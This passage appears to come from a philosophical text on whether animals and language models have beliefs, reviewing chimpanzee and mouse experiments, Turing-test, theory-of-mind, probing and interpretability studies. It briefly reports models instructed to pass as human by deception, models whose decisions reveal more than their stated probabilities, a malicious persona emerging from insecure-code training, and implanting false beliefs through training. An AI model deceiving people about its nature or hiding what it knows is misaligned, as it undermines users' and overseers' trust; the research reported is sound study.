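Halina argues in *There is no special problem of mindreading in nonhuman animals* that the logical problem is a case of the "theoretician's dilemma", a general sceptical puzzle about unobservable things. If a theory uses an unobservable cause to link two sets of observations, someone can always propose a law that links them directly. One could treat electrons this way, or a human child's understanding that her mother can't see her. Psychologists don't have to solve this puzzle before studying children, so Halina thinks they don't have to solve it before studying chimpanzees either.

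This is right about the argument in its most general form. If any rule can be proposed in place of a concept of seeing, even one written after the results are in, then no behaviour could show whether an animal has the concept or follows a rule. This would be true of any subject, not only chimpanzees. A complete list of such rules would resemble Block's lookup table, with an entry for every situation and no explanation of why it has those entries rather than others.

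A particular rule, however, can be a plausible alternative explanation of the competition experiments, whereas a direct law about laboratory readings is not a plausible alternative to electrons. Chimpanzees spend their lives watching each other, so they have every opportunity to learn that a rival facing some food will take it. A useful experiment produces a result that would be improbable under the rules an animal could realistically have learnt or inherited. Researchers used the transparent barriers and the two kinds of cloth for this purpose. In *Animal mindreading*, Heyes attributes the field's difficulties to problems of theory and method, including a failure to work out the alternatives to full mindreading.

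Each control has also made the proposed rule more complicated. A rule about faces became a rule about lines of sight, and then one about lines of sight through materials the animal has itself looked through. Suppose an ape had a single state that responded to all these things and affected how it competed, begged and pointed. As with the rat's two associations, a conceptual functionalist could accept this state as a simple concept of seeing, while a psychofunctionalist would want to know more about how it worked.

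No experiment has yet shown that such a state guides the same apes' behaviour in all these tasks. Chimpanzees did not use their own experience of looking through a mask when they begged, although chimpanzees did use similar experience when they stole food. A concept of seeing should be usable for more than one purpose, so the failure in begging is the best evidence that what chimpanzees have is narrower than our concept. But they may not apply what they understand when they beg from people.

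## Behavioural tests of language models

Giving the same apes many different tasks is slow, but doing this with language models is easy. A researcher can give a model one problem in sixteen forms, for hundreds of cases, without fatigue or memory of earlier trials affecting its answers. It is harder to find problems that a model couldn't solve just by imitating the human writing it was trained on.

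### Passing for human

McDermott said in 2013 that no program had come close to passing a serious Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, report that two have now passed. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes judged which was the person. The players were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

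Every language model received a prompt to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 also received a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly sends fewer than five words at a time and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
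|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who guessed at random would have picked each machine as the human about half the time. Jones and Bergen included Weizenbaum's ELIZA to check that interrogators weren't guessing, and its low score suggests that they could spot a weak machine. GPT-4.5 with its persona scored significantly above 50 per cent in both groups, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. This is a clear advance on the results in Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), where GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of games and real people in 66 per cent.

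The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, which limits what a pass can show. They most often cited the partner's writing style to explain their verdicts. Ignorance was one of the better signs that a partner was human, and some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

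Passing the test gives a little evidence about a system's processing. If Shieber's calculation is right, a table of memorised conversations could not have kept up a five-minute conversation, and ELIZA's few tricks were not enough to pass. But the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without adding to its knowledge, which suggests that much of its success came from its conversational style.

The test is especially poor evidence about belief. GPT-4.5 passed while posing as a teenager with a name and a home town, and it was instructed to hide most of what it could have said about the world. A machine's statements in this game are therefore no guide to its beliefs. Keeping up a false identity might require beliefs, for instance about what one has already claimed, but half the games lasted eight messages or fewer, so the model had few earlier claims to stay consistent with.

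### Stories about false beliefs

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve written versions of the children's false-belief test about Sally and her marble. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate.

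Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, then made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe the bag contained chocolate. Like the transparent barrier in the chimpanzee experiments, this change distinguished an understanding of what others can see from the use of a simpler rule. GPT-3.5 seemed to be following the rule that people in such stories believe labels.

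Models that write out their reasoning before they answer do much better on stories like these. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), such models got almost everything right on a set of psychological tests, including every story about lies, pretend play, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. Some of their errors were reasonable. In one story, a father makes a sarcastic remark about a messy kitchen. Two models considered sarcasm but decided that he had looked only at the part already clean.

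High scores on published stories alone would not satisfy Ullman, because a model may have seen the stories, or many like them, in training. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, therefore had models play games against an opponent whose moves depended on theirs. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models and 67 people always played the employee. The employer was a program that tried to predict how the player would respond to the program's past choices, so a player could earn more by thinking about what the program would predict.

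GPT-5 did about as well as the people over 150 rounds. DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 did worse, but all three improved when the prompt told them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, which was also about the human level. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and outperformed the human players. (The researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models have a bias in the ordinary game.)

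These results are harder to explain by memorised stories, but a model can score well without understanding its opponent. When DeepSeek had to make predictions, its payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1, although its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini's payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that changed their choices more often also tended to earn more, so the prediction prompt may have helped these two models partly by making them less predictable. There is better evidence that GPT-4.1 tracked its opponent, because it predicted the employer's moves significantly better than chance.

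Sohail and colleagues tested these models between August and October 2025, and later models may well do better. But all these tests concern beliefs about other minds, so a model, like the chimpanzees, might fail them and still have beliefs about ordinary things such as popcorn.

### Defining a concept and using it

People who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme can usually apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that this does not hold for language models. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside.

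Their definition starts from the way exams work. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that sorts examples and definitions into correct and incorrect, and *f*\* is the right interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. If someone thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, all her haikus will go wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small "keystone" set of questions *S* that nobody could answer correctly without having the right interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if

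*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*

It passes the exam, in other words, but has misunderstood the concept in a way that no human being would.

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as their keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks in each of two categories, producing an example and editing one. They were wrong about 28 per cent of the time when judging whether something was an example. The researchers report this rate as 0.55 because they use a scale where 1 means guessing, which would get half of the questions wrong.

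A correct definition may be weaker evidence of understanding than this argument needs. Students often recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to notice it in a friend's decision. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry that their tasks were too hard by giving examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Scores from people who had passed the same definition test would be more convincing, especially for psychological biases, where the models had to judge posts from an online forum. When the researchers required some correct uses as well as a definition, the models' later answers were only slightly more reliable.

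Another interpretation is that GPT-4o had a correct idea of what rhymes are but failed to produce one. Its judgement that its own word didn't rhyme suggests this. A singer may similarly know exactly what a perfect fifth is, sing it badly, and hear that she has done so. On either interpretation, though, the information in GPT-4o's definition did not guide what it wrote, and guiding action is part of what a belief is supposed to do.

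To test whether models contradict themselves more generally, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another test, in which the models wrote, answered and graded new questions about a topic. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current models without a retest.

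People could have all of a system's test scores and still disagree about whether it understands. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations in a table and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other calculates the distance from Newton's laws and gets 76 per cent, because its formula ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks understanding consists in good performance will prefer the table, but someone who thinks performance is only evidence of understanding may prefer the formula, because it represents how distance depends on time. This is again the difference between a constitutive and an evidential claim, and it applies equally to the most thorough behavioural study of belief in language models so far.

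### One number behind sixteen answers

A doctor who thinks a patient has a 15 per cent chance of kidney disease should say so if asked. She should also order a test if missing the disease would be much worse than testing a healthy patient, and refuse an even bet that he is ill. If her answers to these questions are consistent with one another, it is natural to say that they come from one belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models' answers are consistent in this way.

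They worked in three domains with 500 cases in each:

- **Kidney disease.** The model receives a real patient's age, blood pressure history and so on, taken from an American health survey, and has to judge whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. The model reads the transcript of a game so far, from one villager's point of view, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf.
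- **Forecasting.** The model reads the description of a social science experiment and judges whether the average result will be higher in condition A than in condition B.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 separate outputs. Three were reports of likelihood: a number between 0 and 1, a choice among five ranges of probability, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented each of four levels of risk in three ways: as a probability threshold for acting, as a bet, and as how much worse one kind of mistake would be than the other.

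The bets show how a belief should combine with what is at stake. Suppose that a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if he does not, and that *p* is the probability of disease. The average gain from accepting is

*rp* − (1 − *p*)

which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). At 9 to 1 a model should therefore accept if its degree of belief is above 1/10, and at 4 to 1 only if it is above 1/5. A model with a degree of belief of 0.15 should take the first bet and refuse the second.

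| Points won if right (1 lost if wrong) | Belief needed | Average gain at a belief of 0.15 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 0.30 − 0.85 = −0.55 | Refuse |
| 4 | 20% | 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25 | Refuse |
| 9 | 10% | 1.35 − 0.85 = +0.50 | Accept |
| 19 | 5% | 2.85 − 0.85 = +2.00 | Accept |

The same thresholds apply if the model is told that missing a case of the disease is *r* times as bad as testing a healthy patient.

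Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each model has a single hidden degree of belief about each case, *z*, which lies between 0 and 1 and affects all 16 outputs. Nobody observes *z* directly. A statistical procedure works out which value best explains the outputs. Without further restrictions this would be too easy, since one number can carry any amount of information. Its first decimal place could stand for the answer to the first question, its second for the answer to the second, and so on. So Smolin and Wilder required *z* to behave like a belief. On average, the reported probability has to equal *z*, and each decision has to follow a simple rule:

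log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Each type of decision has its own α and β, and β has to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

The main test was whether the rule, once fitted on some cases, could predict new ones. For each new case, the researchers estimated *z* from the three reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. They measured success with a concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases with different actual outputs that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give a concordance of 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

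The rule also accurately predicted the strongest models' decisions on new kinds of question. The researchers fitted it on two domains and two ways of presenting the risk, then tested it on the third domain with the third way of presenting the risk. This success would be unlikely if the models had only a set of unconnected habits, one for each kind of question.

Weaker models were much less predictable. Gemma 3 4B's decisions, for example, shifted in the right direction as its estimated belief changed, but the relationship was loose. Many weaker models also showed framing effects, making different decisions about the same risk when the prompt described it differently. They often needed a higher probability to act when acting meant placing a bet. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison, whose thresholds were closest to the instructed ones.

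The framing results matter because concordance alone would be misleading. It measures only whether predictions put cases in the right order, so a model that always required twice the proper probability before betting could still have a perfect score. The finding that strong models also act at roughly the right thresholds is better evidence that they combine degrees of belief with stakes as they should.

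### Would a risk calculator pass?

These experiments resemble the ones with rats and levers. Adams and Dickinson changed how much a rat wanted a food and watched whether it pressed the lever less. Smolin and Wilder changed how much each outcome was worth and checked whether the decision changed too. A state that combines with different stakes to produce different choices plays an important part of the role that common sense gives to belief, so a conceptual functionalist should take the results as strong evidence of belief. For an interpretationist, they are almost exactly the evidence needed to attribute beliefs.

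However, a simple program might do well too. Hospitals use formulas that turn a patient's age, weight and medical history into a probability of disease. A program that combined such a formula with the rule "accept if the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1)" would give perfectly consistent answers to all the questions about kidneys, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient.

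The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a hospital formula cannot also follow a game of Werewolf or forecast an experiment from a description in ordinary English. But it does show what a high score rules out. Smolin and Wilder's results mainly rule out the possibility that a model's answers are unconnected pieces of text, but the model may still work out a new estimate each time. Each prompt repeats the facts of the case and asks the model to reason before it answers, so the model could give consistent answers without keeping any state from one question to the next.

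Whether this matters depends on the theory of belief. People count as believing that 17 is less than 41, although most have never considered it, because they would work it out at once if asked. On a dispositional view, a model that reliably arrives at the same estimate could have a belief in the same sense. A psychofunctionalist might still want to see a stored representation. Smolin and Wilder leave this question open. They claim that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do, and they say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

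They also point out that the decisions in their tests are single choices about yes-or-no facts, which are a small part of what anyone does with a belief. The dog at the door, by contrast, waits, listens, gives up and comes back. A comparable test would follow a model through a long task in which it had to act on an estimate, receive bad news and change its plans.

### When models say one thing and do another

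Other researchers have reached less favourable conclusions. Arka Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet on events in the direction of their stated probabilities and concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that models' confidences "don't align with their actions". If a model says that an event is 60 per cent likely but refuses odds of 2 to 1 on it, its choice doesn't fit its stated probability, because by that probability it gives up an average gain of 0.8 points per point staked.

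The cause of the failure is less obvious. The model may have no settled opinion, so that each question produces its own answer. Or it may have a stable degree of belief but convert it badly into numbers or bets, like a cautious person who never gambles at less than 3 to 1. Smolin and Wilder's method can help distinguish these possibilities. Some value of *z* will predict the model's refusals if they follow a consistent threshold, even an excessive one, but not if they are haphazard. Smolin and Wilder found signs of a consistent but excessive threshold in some of the weaker models.

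Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They then checked whether the stated probability contained all the information about the diagnosis that the decision relied on. Bryan Wilder co-wrote both papers, so they aren't fully independent.

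Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 20 per cent chance of having a disease, but decides to treat only fifty of them. If it really believes that every patient has a 20 per cent chance, the fifty it treats should be no more likely to be ill than the fifty it doesn't. If 30 per cent of the treated patients turn out to be ill and only 10 per cent of the rest, the model must have based its decisions on information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues write that such an agent must "know more than they say".

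The researchers can use this test without knowing which outcomes the model prefers, because the result holds for any agent that chooses, perhaps with some randomness, according to its beliefs and a fixed set of preferences. But an agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would also pass, since its actions would reveal nothing about who was ill. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that decisions shift systematically as the stated probability rises.

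The models did not fully meet the standard. Their decisions revealed information that their reports omitted, although the gap was small for the strongest models. This agrees quite well with a result from Smolin and Wilder. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about probability predicted decisions more than 90 per cent as well as all the other answers combined. It was a much poorer guide to the decisions of weak models.

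So the evidence shows neither that models' reports are worthless nor that we can read a model's beliefs directly off what it says. People's reports have the same limitation, so to find out whether a man trusts his business partner, we ask him and also notice whether he checks the accounts. But we know roughly how people's reports go wrong, for example through vanity or politeness, while a model's training could distort its stated probabilities in ways that nobody has studied.

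### What would hold the belief?

Smolin and Wilder estimate a degree of belief for "the model", but a single network may be used in thousands of conversations at once, and its output may differ between them. If there is a belief that Jamie is a werewolf, it isn't clear what holds that belief.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several answers that philosophers have proposed, drawing on the taxonomy in Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*.

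| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained network, considered as an abstract function | It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones |
| The physical instance | The hardware that runs the network | One conversation can move between data centres, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| The virtual instance | The network as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware | Some services switch to a different network halfway through |
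| The thread | The series of virtual instances that take over a conversation from one another | A single mind would be spread over several networks |

Chalmers prefers the view that we are talking to the thread, because he thinks the thing we talk to should last as long as the conversation seems to and have reasonably coherent beliefs and desires. On this view, a user who is moved from a quick model to a slower reasoning model is still talking to the same thing.

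Jonathan Birch denies that any of the four is a lasting subject. A language model produces text in small steps, running the whole network once for each word or piece of a word. In Birch's view, nothing connects one step to the next except the transcript and the fact that the same network reads it. He thinks this connection is much too weak to support a lasting subject, and he calls the apparent conversational partner an illusion.

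Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript passes between the steps. When the network processes a word, it stores lists of numbers that encode information about that word in its context, and later steps use these lists directly. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the step after the first hundred words or word-pieces can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier steps. They take this as a reason to prefer the virtual instance even to the thread, since the connections run within one network.

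This answers the objection that the links are thin, but the stored numbers add less than their quantity suggests. The network calculated them from the transcript, so a company could delete them between two messages, have the same network recalculate them, and get the same replies. A person who lost her memories could not recover them by rereading her side of a conversation. Birch could therefore say that the transcript and the network are still enough to explain the replies. Beckmann and Butlin could answer that what matters is how the states actually affect one another while the system runs, and a functionalist should have some sympathy with that answer.

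Beckmann and Butlin also suggest that the subject of belief could be a persona, either within one conversation or wherever the model adopts it. Developers train a chatbot to behave as a particular helpful character, and small changes can replace that character with another. After further training on nothing but insecure code, some models began to behave like a broadly malicious character in conversations unrelated to code. The same dispositions appeared across conversations, which is a reason to look for a subject larger than a single conversation but narrower than the whole model.

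GPT-4.5's Turing test shows why it matters whether beliefs belong to the model or to the persona it adopts. Suppose that an interrogator asks the 19-year-old played by GPT-4.5 something the model could easily answer, and he types that he has no idea. This may be an honest report if beliefs belong to the persona, but it is a pretence if they belong to the model. Palminteri and Wu's worry that models can adopt any persona on command therefore counts most against the claim that the model itself holds beliefs about who it is and what it likes. It counts less against the claim that the model believes Canberra is Australia's capital, provided that the model keeps using the right capital in every role except those where the character is supposed to be ignorant.

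### Sharing a line of reasoning

Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question experimentally. They gave a model a case, such as a player who might be a werewolf, and had it write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely this was. They then started five new conversations with each piece and asked for a probability in each conversation. With 30 cases per domain, this produced 750 answers (30 × 5 × 5) in each domain for each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

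About half of the variation among answers to the same case was associated with the piece of reasoning that came first, so the answers did not depend only on the model and the facts of the case. Conversations about the same player tended to agree more when they began with the same reasoning than when they began with different reasoning. Reports that followed one piece of reasoning generally predicted decisions that followed the same piece better than decisions that followed another, though they usually had some success with both.

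The figure of one half covers only differences between answers about the same patient, game or experiment, not differences between cases. It shows that, for these two models, the same network given the same evidence in two conversations can reach noticeably different opinions and act on them. It does not mean that half of each belief belongs to the model and half to the conversation.

This seems less strange once we separate the places where a system can keep information. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin 2026) distinguishes what training has stored in the network, what is in the text of the current conversation, and what a surrounding program keeps in separate files. The capital of Australia is stored in the network, so the model can use it in nearly every conversation. A conclusion that Jamie is probably a werewolf exists only in the conversation where the model reached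 it. The party plans of the agent in Smallville were in a file, and would have remained there if the network had been replaced. Lin warns against treating fluent text as evidence that a system has beliefs, but a philosopher more willing to attribute them could assign different beliefs to different parts of the system.

The same method could test whether a belief belongs to a model or to a persona it adopts. A researcher could have one model play two characters, estimate a degree of belief from what the first says about a patient, and use it to predict the second's decisions. If each character's statements predicted the other's decisions as accurately as its own, the opinion about the patient would be better attributed to the model than to either character.

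## Evidence from inside brains and neural networks

Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden degree of belief from what a model wrote, without examining its network. For a functionalist, a belief is a state that the right inputs cause, that affects other states, and that contributes to many different actions. Behaviour shows only the inputs and outputs, so researchers who rely on it have to infer everything in between. For example, the parity automaton and the device that keeps a running total give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, so nobody could tell them apart without opening them.

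A researcher who can record and change internal states can directly test the states that come between perception and behaviour. If she thinks a certain state is a dog's belief that food is in the left-hand box, she can check whether seeing the food there produces that state. She can then produce the state artificially and see whether the dog goes left. Nobody has done this with a dog, but neuroscientists have done something similar with mice.

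### A shock that happened somewhere else

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a box in which nothing bad had happened to them. The hippocampus is a part of the brain that animals need for remembering events. The researchers altered the mice so that neurons active at a chosen time would make a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food prevented this until the researchers withheld the drug. Blue light from an optical fibre could then switch those neurons on again.

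The experiment had four steps:

1. Off the drug, a mouse explored box A. The cells that were active in its dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, became sensitive to light.
2. The mouse went back on the drug, which prevented any further labelling.
3. The next day, the mouse received shocks to its feet in a different box, B, while light reactivated the cells from box A.
4. Over the next two days, the researchers put the mouse in box A and in a new box, C, and measured how much it froze.

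Rodents typically freeze when they are afraid. *Revolutions in Neuroscience* describes the ordinary version of this procedure, in which a mouse that has been shocked in a cage freezes when it returns there. Ramirez's mice froze in box A, where they had never been shocked, and did not freeze more than usual in box C.

Two control groups tested whether the shocks had simply made the mice nervous of boxes. One group went through the same training, but their cells carried only a coloured marker, so the light had no effect on them. The other group had light-sensitive cells but received no light during the shocks. Neither group showed the extra freezing in box A. In another version, the mice visited both A and C before the shocks, and the researchers labelled and reactivated the cells from only one of these boxes. The mice feared that box and not the other.

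Being in box A activates the labelled cells, and their activity can become linked with a shock, whether the box or a beam of light triggers that activity. Later, light alone made the trained mice freeze in a fourth, unfamiliar box. The false memory also interacted with the real one, since mice that had received light during the shocks froze less in box B than mice that had not. Ramirez and colleagues compare this with ordinary learning, in which two signals that appear together before a shock each become less frightening than they would if presented alone.

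The choice of cells also mattered. The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where the groups of cells activated by exploring two different boxes overlapped by about 30 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus. The researchers suggest that CA1 may distinguish places more by the timing of activity than by which cells are active. If so, switching on the right cells at the wrong times would not reproduce the state that box A normally causes.

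### Does the mouse believe that the box is dangerous?

Freezing is a narrow and fairly automatic response, so on its own it is weak evidence of belief. A mouse might have only a link from the box A cells to fear. The researchers themselves describe the cells' activity as a conditioned stimulus, the term psychologists use for Pavlov's bell.

They also found a second kind of behaviour. They labelled the cells that were active while the mice were in one of two connected chambers, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice elsewhere. When the mice could move freely between the chambers, they spent more time in the one where no cells had been labelled. Mice with only the coloured marker divided their time equally. The implanted state can therefore lead a mouse to keep still in one situation and stay away in another, which makes it more like a belief that the place is dangerous than a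 single reflex would be.

However, the experiment did not test how this state combines with what the mouse wants. A researcher could place food in the feared chamber and vary how hungry the mouse is, much as Adams and Dickinson varied how much their rats wanted sugar pellets. If the mouse weighed the food against the danger, and still avoided the chamber when the food was elsewhere, a conceptual functionalist would have good reason to say that it had a false belief about the chamber. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the mouse has an internal state that stands for a place, can acquire new connections, and can misrepresent what happened there.

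A later study used the procedure on memories that mice normally seem to forget as they grow up. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes mice that explored a box when they were 17 days old. At 63 days, the experimenters reactivated the cells that had been active during that visit while giving the mice shocks in another box. The mice then froze in the first box. Some trace of the early visit had therefore survived, which an observer would have missed by looking only at how adult mice ordinarily behave.

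### Reading a network with a probe

The inside of a language model is easier to study than a mouse's brain. Researchers can record every number the network calculates, change any of them, and run the same sentence again as often as they like. But there are a great many numbers, and researchers have to work out what, if anything, each one represents.

One common tool is a probe, a small separate program that takes some of the network's internal numbers, called activations, and tries to classify what the network is processing. A simple probe for truth calculates

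score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations at some point in the network after it has processed a sentence. Researchers feed the network many sentences they know to be true or false, and adjust the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b until the score is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. If there were only two activations, each sentence would be a point on a sheet of paper and the probe would be a straight line between the true sentences and the false ones. The probe never receives the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this with working out from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

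A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the network uses it. The noise of a car engine carries information about how fast the engine is turning, and a mechanic can learn to judge the speed from it, but the engine does not use the noise to regulate its speed. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss Harding's criteria for representation, which distinguish carrying information from using it. An internal pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the pattern in the right way to do its task, and the pattern could in principle be wrong.

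The difference matters to functionalists because a state's effects are part of what makes it a belief. If nothing later in the network depends on a pattern, the pattern can't be a belief, however accurately a probe reads it.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like. All of them are matters of degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Main difficulty |
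|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded answers are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | Other properties go together with truth in the test sentences, such as being easy to check online |
| Coherence | The answers fit together logically and do not change when someone rephrases the sentence | Being what most Westerners believe may be nearly as consistent as being true |
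| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works for cities, numbers and other subjects | The pattern for truth may differ from one kind of sentence to another |
| Use | The model uses the state, together with other information, to work out what to write | Nobody has a full account of how the model works, so it is hard to say what the proper use would be |

Early research on truth probes shows why one standard is not enough. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they tested the probes on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Training the probes on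 some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes may have detected something like whether the things in a sentence usually go together, as Paris, capitals and France do even when the sentence contains "not".

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth through coherence instead, which doesn't require researchers to know the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer who thinks it probably is should also think it probably isn't odd. Their method was also unreliable when sentences contained negations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later looked for more reliable patterns, and found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

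This last result counts against uniformity but is only weak evidence against belief. A model might represent truth in different ways for different subjects, and as far as anyone knows, so might a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because they want a method researchers can apply to new subjects. A model without uniform representations might still have beliefs that are hard to find. Coherence and use are closer to the role functionalists have in mind, because they concern how states relate to one another and to what the model does.

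The two philosophers chose to look inside models partly because they doubted that a model's behaviour could reveal stable beliefs. A researcher can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model can't spend the money and may not care about it. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this reason, since strong models adjusted their decisions to imaginary stakes much as a believer would. There is still a reason to look inside, because these results do not show which internal state, if any, produced the consistent answers.

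To test whether a system uses a representation, researchers have to intervene. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day, and a probe indicates that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. A researcher can push the model's activations towards the pattern for falsehood and ask again. If the model now recommends holding a newspaper over one's head, the representation helped produce the original recommendation.

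### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of such an intervention. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that Austin is the capital of Texas. Its output is the same either way, because it writes nothing down before it answers.

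The researchers could not read the steps directly, because single neurons in such a network usually respond to many unrelated things. So they built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable idea. They labelled features by looking at the texts in which they were active, grouped those with similar meanings, and traced which groups affected which. This led them to hypothesise that the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

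They then tested the hypothesis in the original model:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but the features that prepare the model to say some capital hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals.
- When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

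The swap is the most informative test because, if the model had only a stored link from the whole sentence to "Austin", exchanging one state for another partway through the computation should not have produced the other state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps, but they also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside these steps. The direct route need not count against the model, since someone who grew up in Dallas can probably give the answer without thinking about which state she is in, and could still work it out.

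The same researchers found signs of planning. When asked for a rhyming couplet, the model wrote a first line ending in "grab it" and a second ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and changing them then affected how the line ended. This state seems more like an aim than a belief, but it matters here because beliefs explain action only in combination with aims. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

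These results may not generalise far, because the tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The readable substitute also reproduces the original model imperfectly. But the evidence from the swaps does not depend on every detail of the traced route, since the researchers made the swaps in the original model and could see the answer change. The swaps show that this model sometimes reasons in two steps, but not how often.

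### Teaching a model something false

A single answer about Texas is weak evidence of how widely a model uses a piece of information. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false information and checked how widely the models used it. One false claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

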